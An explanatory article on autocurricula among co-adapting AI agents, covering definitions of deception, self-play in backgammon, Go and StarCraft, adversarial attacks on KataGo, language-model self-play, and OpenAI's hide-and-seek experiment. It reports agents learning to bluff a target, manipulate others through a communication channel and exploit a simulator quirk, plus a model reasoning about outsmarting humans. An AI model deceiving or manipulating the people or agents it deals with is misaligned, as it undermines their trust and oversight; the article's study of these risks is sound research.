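# Autocurricula among co-adapting AI agents, and when they produce deception and manipulation

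## What an autocurriculum is and what counts as deception

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents generate for one another, with no designer setting the tasks. As each agent gets better at dealing with the others, it changes what they have to learn next. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) at the AI laboratory DeepMind coined the term in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* and illustrated it with the board game Go. If one player places black stones alone on the 19 by 19 grid, aiming to surround as much territory as possible, the best solution is to run stones along the edge. Once the player has found that by trial and error, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns this trivial puzzle into a game that has occupied people for thousands of years, because Black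 now has to work around White's stones.

Leibo and colleagues were interested in autocurricula because agents that set tasks for one another might ease a shortage of good tasks, which they called "the problem problem". Researchers were training programs in increasingly rich simulated worlds, and what a program could learn depended on which worlds people had time to build. When agents set the tasks instead, nobody chooses which skills they learn, and they may learn to mislead one another because doing so can help them succeed.

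### How one agent's progress becomes another's task

An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts in it and pursues a goal. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. For example, an agent plays a game many times, and the actions that tended to come before a win become more frequent. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most reward against a fixed set of opponents. Policies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone.

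Co-adaptation means that two or more agents each change in response to changes in the others, and an autocurriculum is the series of tasks that results. Suppose two players compete, and the second uses strategy A, against which the first scores the same whatever it does. The first player has nothing to learn until the second switches to strategy B, against which one of the first player's options scores better than the other. Over many games, the first player's policy shifts toward that option. The second player now faces a new opponent, against which B may be a poor choice. If so, it changes again, which gives the first player another new task. The most common way to set up an autocurriculum is self-play, in which a program trains against current or past copies of itself. The opponent is then always about as good as the learner, and the learner learns to exploit the same mistakes it makes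 itself.

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing a strategy and carrying it out are the same act. In most settings, an agent must also learn how to implement its strategy. An agent that chooses to raid its neighbour, for example, has to learn the long string of elementary movements needed to get there, find a gap in the fence and carry the food home. When a rival changes strategy, the agent may therefore have to work out both what to do and how to do it. Leibo and colleagues think much of the value of an autocurriculum lies in helping with the second problem, implementation. A learner easily settles into a mediocre method that no small change improves, and can stay there indefinitely. If its rivals keep changing, that method stops working well and the learner has to find another.

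In standard reinforcement learning, an agent must trade off exploiting what it already knows against exploring actions that look worse, in case they turn out better. Among co-adapting agents, one that only does what currently looks best will still end up in unfamiliar situations, because the others change around it. This is called "exploration by exploitation". A program could therefore learn a misleading trick just by following reward while its opponents change, even with no built-in tendency to experiment.

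An autocurriculum may escalate, stall or go round in circles, depending on the game and the training method. Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the three moves forever. Learners in richer games also cycle if they forget their defence against an old strategy, because that strategy starts to work again. Successful self-play systems mostly deal with this by training against a large and varied stock of past opponents. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect the process to approach an equilibrium, after which there is nothing new to respond to. In Go and chess, the process kept producing new ideas for far longer, and AlphaGo is its best-known product.

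All these challenges come from rivals, and Leibo and colleagues call them exogenous. An endogenous challenge comes from conflict inside a group. For example, when herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing one more animal, so everyone does, and the grass disappears. No single herder can fix this by holding back. The group can fix it by punishing over-grazers, but each herder would rather leave the punishing to the others. Solving this second dilemma tends to create another. A group might rely on reputation instead, but Leibo and colleagues observe that its members may then try to cheat by inflating their reputations. In that case, an attempt to cooperate creates a motive for deception without any outside rival.

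### The sources in biology

The competitive half of the theory comes from evolutionary biology. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs argued that an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, changes the selection pressure on another, such as its prey. The prey evolves a counter-adaptation, which changes the pressure on the predator, and an unstable escalation can follow. They listed several possible outcomes. One side may go extinct. One side may reach its optimum and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point that neither can locally improve on, as flowers and bees perhaps have. Or the race may cycle indefinitely, as in rock-paper-scissors.

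Dawkins and Krebs use cuckoos as an example of deception. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts are very good at spotting a cuckoo's egg but very bad at spotting a cuckoo's chick. The life-dinner principle may partly explain why hosts are still fooled by the chick, even though both sides can adapt. Under this principle, a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection, as when a hare runs for its life and the fox chasing it runs only for its dinner. A cuckoo chick that fails to pass as the host's own loses everything, while a host that falls for it loses one brood. A victim that is free to adapt can therefore still lose the race because it has less at stake.

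The idea that social life in particular drives intelligence is older still. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes are so clever in the laboratory when their lives in the forest seem so undemanding. After watching gorillas for two months, he concluded that they had little to do but eat, sleep and play. He proposed that apes need their intelligence to deal with one another, and suggested that Robinson Crusoe's real difficulties began when Man Friday arrived. A social animal gains both by preserving its group and by "exploiting and out-manoeuvring others within it", and because the others are doing the same, it has to plan ahead as a chess player does. If outwitting others leads to more offspring, any inherited trait that helps will spread, and every animal will face cleverer opponents. Humphrey called this irreversible process a ratchet. He expected it to stop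 when settling a social argument took more time than an animal could spare.

Leibo and colleagues cite Humphrey for the theory that the need to manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy drove the growth of human intelligence. That is a fair account of the ratchet, but in Humphrey's essay clever manipulators are only part of what it produces. He argued that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together", and he thought that sympathy, a tendency to make another's goals partly one's own, usually tempers selfishness. He admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and named wolves (very social, perhaps not clever enough) and orang-utans (clever, perhaps not social enough) as apparent exceptions. For a proper test, he proposed giving an animal an opponent whose behaviour changes partly in response to the animal's own, possibly a computer-controlled "social robot".

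### What counts as deception

Whether an autocurriculum has produced deception depends on how deception is defined, and the definition is awkward to apply to programs. On the traditional definition, given in James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so an attempt that fools nobody doesn't count. Deception doesn't require a statement. Kant's example is packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the example of dummies and feints in sport. A true statement can also deceive. Bill Clinton's remark "There is no improper relationship" was in the present tense, and on the usual reading he meant people to conclude that there had never been one.

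This definition is hard to apply to a neural network because it requires intention, and it is controversial whether such systems intend or believe anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as having that belief. Researchers who study deception in animals face the same difficulty.

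Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues took a similar approach in 2023, defining deception in causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what, who sees what and who gains from it, with arrows for cause and effect. One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold: it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the proposition although it is false, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the conditions and notes that true statements and strategic omissions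 can meet them.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) apply the definition to a small war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the signaller knows its strength, which is therefore private information, meaning a fact that one agent knows and another would need in order to choose well. The signaller defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

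If a weak signaller honestly retreats, the target attacks and the signaller earns 1. If it defends, it earns 2 instead, because the target takes it for a strong one. So every signaller defends. The target then does best to spare all defenders, since nine in ten are strong. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

The weak signaller is deceiving the target, because it meets all the conditions. The target has a false belief, since it acts exactly as it would if it had observed strength and would have attacked if it had observed weakness. The signaller acts with intention, since it defends in order to influence the target's decision. If the target were certain to hold off anyway, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 instead of 2. Finally, the signaller does not believe that it is strong. By the behavioural test, it has no belief about its strength,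 since it defends whether it is strong or weak. When Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller with no safeguards, it learned this bluff.

The verdict is odd, though, because the target's confidence is accurate. It is 90% confident that a defender is strong, and it is right 90% of the time. Seeing a defence does not raise its confidence, because everyone defends. By defending, the weak signaller only avoids revealing that it is weak. Bluffing against a fully adapted victim thus comes close to mere concealment, and someone who thinks of beliefs as probabilities could deny that the target believes anything false. Philosophers have a related dispute about bargaining. Thomas Carson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that two hardened negotiators who both expect misstatements are not lying when they misstate their limits, because neither vouches for the truth of what he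 says. The target is still worse off than it would be with an honest signaller, averaging 0.9 a game instead of 1, and it cannot recover the difference by changing its own policy alone.

Another approach defines deception without reference to the deceiver's state of mind. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to accomplish some outcome other than the truth. Their preprint, *AI Deception* (2023), says that what matters for risk is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. This definition is broad enough to include a language model that repeats the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, on the grounds that its training rewarded imitating text rather than being right. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) agrees that such a definition is useful for classifying risks, but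 argues that it is too coarse to show why a model misled anyone. A model may repeat a misconception merely because its training made the false continuation likely.

A functional definition with one more condition works better for agents that learn. It counts behaviour as deception if the behaviour causes false beliefs in others and persists because those beliefs benefit the deceiver. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a version of this definition, in which a signal leads the receiver to form a false belief and act on it, and the sender benefits. It traces the approach partly to work by Krebs and Dawkins on animal signals. One way to test for the added condition is to remove the benefit, train the agent further, and see whether the behaviour fades. The knuckle myth would not fade, because its persistence did not depend on anyone believing it.

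Manipulation is broader than deception: it means steering another agent's behaviour to one's own benefit by acting on what it believes or wants, whether or not false beliefs are involved. A sincere threat, for example, can manipulate without deceiving. Read literally, the definition also covers an ordinary offer of payment, so finding that an agent manipulates is less damning than finding that it deceives.

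We can see how the definitions differ by turning the war game into a siege. Two learning programs play repeatedly, one as a weak garrison and the other as its besieger. The garrison has four possible moves.

| The garrison's move | Traditional definition (intent) | Causal-game definition | Systematic false beliefs | Functional definition with benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feint: it marches a column north, with no plan to fight, to draw troops from the south gate | Yes, if a program can intend | Yes, if it would stay put were the troops going north anyway | Yes, if the pattern is regular | Yes, if the feint persists because the troops move |
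| Bluff: it mans the walls as a strong garrison would | Yes, if a program can intend | Yes, as in the war game | Yes, if the pattern is regular | Yes, if the bluff persists because attackers hold off |
| Withheld fact: it keeps quiet about its spoiled grain | Only if the silence makes the besieger think the grain is sound | Only if the besieger acts as though it had seen sound grain, and the silence serves to bring that about | Only if such silences regularly mislead | Only if the besieger's mistake is what keeps the garrison silent |
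| False statement: it announces that the grain is sound | Yes, if it means to mislead and the besieger believes it | Yes, if the besieger acts on it and the garrison intended that | Yes, if such announcements regularly mislead | Yes, if announcements persist because besiegers believe them |

The feint and the bluff are easy to classify. The withheld fact is harder, because a besieger with no view about the grain is ignorant rather than mistaken. Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, still count keeping a person from a true belief as deception. Mahon sets out the opposing case, that this only leaves the person ignorant. Whether the false statement deceives depends on the listener. An announcement uses none of the garrison's resources and doesn't bind it to anything, so game theorists would call it cheap talk. A besieger that has learned to ignore announcements won't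 form a false belief from one, so even a plain lie won't deceive it.

### The claim about co-adaptation

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) connect autocurricula with manipulation. They argue that interacting agents repeatedly exploit one another's weaknesses, which forces each to fix its own and gain new abilities. This produces autocurricula and "ever-more sophisticated strategies". The effect helped make systems like AlphaGo superhuman. They warn that it could "run rampant" once AI systems are deployed and adapting to one another, and produce capabilities for ends that people do not understand.

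Hammond and colleagues give two experimental examples. In the first, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools. In the second, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel, in a mixed-motive rather than zero-sum setting, meaning that the agents' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from dispositions. Competition might select for dishonest dispositions in AI systems, as it plausibly did in humans, but an agent may become more deceptive only after it can deceive reliably.

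If co-adaptation forces agents to repair their weaknesses, it should make speakers better at fooling listeners, but it should also make listeners harder to fool, because gullibility is a weakness too. The mechanism alone doesn't determine which side gets ahead. When agents train together and one deceives another, mutual adaptation could have caused the deception. It could equally have only allowed an existing tendency to show, or more adaptation could have made the deception disappear. Three questions help to distinguish these explanations.

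*Was deception in the rules or the reward?* Some games give a player a secret identity that it must hide to win. If a program learns to lie in such a game, the designers' choice of game explains why it lies, and co-adaptation can explain at most how well it does so. Games with hidden cards are an intermediate case, because bluffing isn't written into the rules but the rules make it a useful strategy.

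*Was the deception present before the agents interacted?* A network that starts from random settings has not yet learned to deceive, but a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a good deal of lying. For a language model, it is therefore useful to compare how often it deceives before and after the agents adapt to each other, or to compare co-adapting agents with an agent trained against fixed opponents.

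*Were the victims able to adapt?* Sahbane and colleagues held the target's policy fixed while the signaller trained. A trick that works on a frozen opponent may only show that this opponent's policy had a flaw. Training the exploited agents further against the agent that exploited them would test this. If the trick then stops working, co-adaptation has removed it. In the war game the trick would survive, because sparing every defender is the target's best response as long as most defenders are strong. If nine in ten defenders had been weak, sparing them all would have been wrong nine times in ten, and further training would have taught the target to attack.

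## Self-play in backgammon, Go and StarCraft

The first convincing evidence that a program could reach expert level by playing only against itself came from backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how a neural network developed at IBM reached that level.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces around a board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. TD-Gammon's network estimates how the game will end from a given position. To choose a move, the program scores every position it could reach with the current roll and picks the best one for the side whose turn it is. It played both sides during training.

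It learned by comparing each estimate with the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and, one move later, a 70% chance. The later estimate comes from closer to the end of the game, so it is probably better. The learning rule therefore adjusts the network so that it would have scored the earlier position slightly nearer to 70%. At step t, the change in the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) is

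α × (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × the sum, over every step k up to t, of λ^(t−k) × ∇Y[k]

Here Y is the network's estimate, α is a small constant that sets the size of the correction, and ∇Y[k] is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate at step k. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1, so older estimates get smaller corrections. After the last move, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so a win or loss gradually affects the estimates for positions from much earlier in the game.

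The network started with random weights, so it played at random, and its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own, and it picked up subtler ideas after several tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, a network whose only input was the position of the pieces had caught up with Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games.

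TD-Gammon also received Neurogammon's hand-designed descriptions of a position, so it was not purely self-taught. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top human players. Version 2.1 finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, after 40 games. TD-Gammon changed how people play. For about thirty years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved a piece to an exposed point and gambled that the opponent would miss it. TD-Gammon preferred to split its two rearmost pieces. A few leading players tried this, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments.

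Tesauro thought the dice were part of the explanation. They push the game into positions that neither side would have chosen, so the network trains on a wide range of them. He warned that in a game without dice, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow part of the game and develop "some horrible strategy" that works well enough against itself.

### AlphaGo Zero

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 began by imitating human experts and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. Go has no dice to vary play, but AlphaGo Zero's designers added random noise to its choice of moves so that it would try unusual ones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the training loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

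1. A neural network looks at the board and gives a probability for each move, plus an estimate of who will win.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. It concentrates on moves that the network likes or that have turned out well in earlier simulations, while still checking some that it has rarely visited. The moves it visits most are usually much better than the network's first guess.
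3. The program plays whole games against itself, using the search to choose each move.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's preferences and to predict who actually won. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats.

A new network replaced the current best in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals.

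AlphaGo Zero discovered and then dropped several openings during training. Go players have standard corner sequences, called joseki. Ten hours into training, AlphaGo Zero most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also use, and later it switched to a variation of its own. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaZero, a version that plays chess and shogi as well as Go, also adopted and later dropped some chess openings. They presume that it had found them to be inferior, so dropping an old strategy isn't always a failure of training.

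### Why self-play can go round in circles

Forgetting an old strategy does harm when it was a defence against something. Silver and colleagues did not see this problem in AlphaGo Zero, whose strength rose smoothly during training. But Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that found circular relationships, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, among versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen.

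Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose the first agent always plays rock, and each new agent trains only against the latest one. The second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Every agent beats its predecessor in every game, so the record looks like steady progress, but the fourth agent is the same as the first.

In fictitious play, each new agent trains against all earlier agents equally often. The second agent still plays paper. The third faces one rock and one paper. Against that pool, paper earns an average of 1/2 a game, scissors 0 and rock −1/2, so the third agent also plays paper. The fourth faces one rock and two papers, against which paper and scissors tie at 1/3. Ties in the table go to the move that the latest agent didn't play, so the fourth agent plays scissors.

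| Agent | Trained against the latest agent only | Trained against all earlier agents | Pool afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) | Most a newcomer can earn per game against the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
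| 7 | Rock | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |
| 8 | Paper | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1/8 |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |

The newest agent still rotates through the three moves, and anyone who knows its current move can beat it every time. But the pool improves, because a player who picks one of its members at random for each game gets closer and closer to playing each move a third of the time, a strategy nobody can exploit.

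Fictitious play gives every past agent equal weight. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Policy Space Response Oracles, a method that allows other weights. It keeps a set of policies for each player and plays them against one another to fill in a table of average scores. It uses the table to compute a mixture of policies for each player, then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible against the other players' mixture. It adds the new policy to the set and repeats the process. Fictitious play is the special case where the weights are equal, and the rock-paper-scissors cycle results from putting all the weight on the latest opponent.

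A third option is to train each newcomer against the equilibrium of the table so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the newcomer is paper. With rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the newcomer is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the process ends because no newcomer can beat it. Lanctot and colleagues noted that in larger games, policies trained only against equilibrium opponents may fail in parts of the game that those opponents never reach. As a compromise, they gave every policy in the set at least a small weight.

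### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time. Each chooses one of three races and sees only what their own units can see. Strategies often beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and DeepMind found that even fictitious play didn't produce strong agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar in a league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. Most of the players were frozen copies of three kinds of agent that were still training.

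- Main agents, one for each race, try to beat everyone. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past players, with the hardest opponents coming up most often.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents. They join the league once they beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when their time runs out, and then start afresh.
- League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

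Hard opponents get extra weight because equal weights can hide a serious weakness. If one of 900 players beats an agent every time, the agent can ignore that player and lose only about one game in 900. Vinyals and colleagues instead weight an opponent by (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating it. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

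An exploiter may be a poor all-round player. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to win against everyone. In smaller-scale tests, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four. The same tests measured forgetting by each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against. Plain self-play averaged 46%, while methods that kept past opponents in training averaged about 70%.

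Agents in the league also abandoned old strategies. They favoured risky early attacks at first, but later gave these up for approaches such as building a stronger economy, according to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*. The January version beat two professionals 5–0 each, and the final version ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's European server. The evaluation games were anonymous, though, and Vinyals and colleagues say that they don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if the same people played it repeatedly. The exploiters trained in a later project, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, were much better at finding weaknesses, so AlphaStar's own exploiters had probably missed some.

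AlphaStar also depended heavily on human data. Its agents began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and training penalised them for straying too far from this imitated play. An agent that has only learned to fight with ground units will lose if it uses aircraft clumsily, so trial and error alone is unlikely to lead it to good air play. In the smaller tests, agents trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149.

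### What self-play leaves out

Tesauro's worry about narrow practice also applied to superhuman Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to beat KataGo, a strong open-source program that learned mainly through self-play. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversaries learned. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat them.

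Their best attack lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first trained KataGo on hand-built examples of the attack. The second alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third used a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

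The weakness covered a whole class of positions and survived several rounds of the attack-and-repair process that is supposed to remove such flaws, so I would draw a broader conclusion from it than from a single bad position. An autocurriculum covers the parts of a game that its own players steer into. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result measured strength against an opponent that plays conventional good Go, and a program's record against its past selves wouldn't reveal a weakness that they all share.

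### Self-play for language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) used self-play in simple two-player games to improve language models' reasoning. The games included noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game. Training a small model on the poker game alone raised its scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests by roughly 8 percentage points. Poker and negotiation both reward misleading an opponent, but the study was designed to measure reasoning, and we can't tell from the test scores whether the model also learned to bluff.

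*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to programming puzzles instead of board games. One model both invents the puzzles and solves them, and it is rewarded most for inventing puzzles that it can solve only occasionally. A computer runs the code to check each answer, so the solver gains nothing from an answer that is persuasive but wrong. The researchers noticed one worrying passage, in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to outsmart both machines and less intelligent humans. That is a reason to look further, but it isn't evidence that the model misled anyone.

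Without an outside check, a model can drift into error. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model writes questions for another, and the solver's most frequent answer counts as correct. These majority answers became less accurate as the questions got harder. The result resembles Tesauro's self-consistent bad strategy, and the errors arose without any deception.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) adapts the method of Lanctot and colleagues by having language models write policies as code. People can read these policies, so a deliberate bluff should be easier to find in them than in the weights of a neural network.

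### Was any of this deceptive?

Both players see the whole board in backgammon and Go, so neither can misreport a position. Agents therefore had little opportunity to learn to lie in these games, even as their skill rose over decades. But in the ring attack, KataGo acts as if its ring were safe although every stone is visible, and the adversary keeps using the attack because of that mistake. This arguably counts as deception under the functional definition, though most Go players would call it a trap. The attack came from training one side against a frozen opponent, so it is poor evidence that mutual adaptation produces deception.

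StarCraft leaves much more room for deception, because each player has to scout to find out what the other is doing. The 2023 preprint by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, *AI Deception*, cites a news article for its claim that AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction with no intention of attacking there. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* goes further and describes AlphaStar showing false troop positions, citing Vinyals and colleagues. But the main text of their paper describes no feints, and neither do DeepMind's two announcements. The closest example is in the January announcement, which mentions agents sacrificing two flying units to disrupt an opponent's workers, a tactic that works whether or not the opponent believes anything false.

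The preprint also says that these deceptive abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active players. AlphaStar ranked above that share of players, which isn't the same as beating them, and nobody has shown how much feinting contributed to the ranking.

AlphaStar learned from human games, and human players feint, so it may well have feinted too. A feint in one of its matches therefore wouldn't show that league training had taught it to deceive. A better test would compare how often AlphaStar feinted after imitation alone and after league training, and check whether opponents moved their troops in response. DeepMind released replays of its online games, including those of the version trained only by imitation, so researchers could at least start counting feints.

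## Hide-and-seek: six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Unlike AlphaStar, they had no human games to imitate and learned only from the game and one another.

### The game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab and drag nearby objects, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. Agents cannot send messages.

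A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40%, so the hiders have 96 steps to run away or rearrange the arena. Nobody earns any reward during this period. At every later step, the hiders each get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. They earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp, so they have a reason to use one only if it helps them hide or seek.

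The agents trained by self-play. One policy network controlled both teams, though each agent acted only on its own observations. Giving each agent its own network also produced all six stages described below, but took more games.

### The six stages

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. Each skill made the other more useful.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts. During the preparation phase they pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and hid inside. This was worth the trouble because the seekers had become good at catching sight of hiders in the open.
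3. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to a fort, climb it and jump in. Chasing no longer worked against hiders behind locked boxes.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building a fort. This uses up preparation time, so it pays only against seekers that use ramps.
5. By 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned "box surfing". They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort. They needed this because the hiders had locked the ramps too far away to be of direct use.
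6. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes as well as the ramps before building. Loose boxes had been harmless until the seekers started surfing on them. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this last stage at 458 million games.

Box surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this whether or not the agent is on the ground. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it.

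The final defence was only partly successful. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it. Baker and colleagues attribute this to one or two hiders often not having time to lock every box before the seekers start moving. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The available objects also shaped the agents' counter-strategies. In a simpler arena where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders countered the same threat by pulling the ramp into their room and then blocking the doors with boxes.

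### What the sequence depended on

Baker and colleagues repeated the main experiment from three different random starting points (seeds). Their network had 1.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and took 34 hours and 132.3 million games to reach stage four, a little more than the 110 million games implied by the rounded timings above.

Batch size, the amount of experience in each training update, made a large difference. The standard batch held 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving it barely changed the number of games needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the small-batch runs did not reach stage four in the allotted number of games, so longer runs might have reached it.

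Training also relied on a second network that estimated future rewards using a view of the entire arena, which the agents did not have when they played. When the researchers restricted this network to what an agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps.

The agents went through fewer stages when the arena varied less from game to game.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
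|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Walls seem to have mattered most, probably because a wall already forms part of a fort, so the hiders can find a working shelter by chance after moving only a box or two. In an empty arena, they have to place several boxes correctly before their reward improves. In some arenas without walls, the hiders never built forts and carried boxes around as shields instead. An autocurriculum can therefore stall even though better strategies exist, because the agents don't find them.

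A later project shows how much the original agents' progress depended on rivalry. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, used flying agents and reproduced chasing and fort building, but not the full sequence of strategies. They trained the hiders in a series of increasingly difficult arenas and rewarded them for blocking doors and windows. Without the series of arenas, the hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps. Kamal and colleagues say that their forts appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million. The two speeds are not comparable, because the original figure is 25 million whole games, or about 6 billion steps, and the original hiders got no reward for blocking anything.

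### Curiosity and the transfer tests

Rewarding curiosity, like competition, can get agents to explore. Baker and colleagues tested this in the same kind of arena, with no hiding or seeking. In the simplest version, an agent earned 0.1/√N for reaching a situation it had already visited N times, so the reward shrank with each visit.

The results depended on what counted as a new situation. When only the positions of the boxes counted, the agents moved around a lot and pushed the boxes. When everything an agent could observe counted, there were so many new situations that the agents had little reason to touch the boxes and moved them much less. A more sophisticated curiosity method did slightly better. None of these agents built shelters. To get useful behaviour out of curiosity, a designer has to decide in advance which features are interesting. In hide-and-seek, no one had to choose the important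 objects, because the opponents' behaviour made them important.

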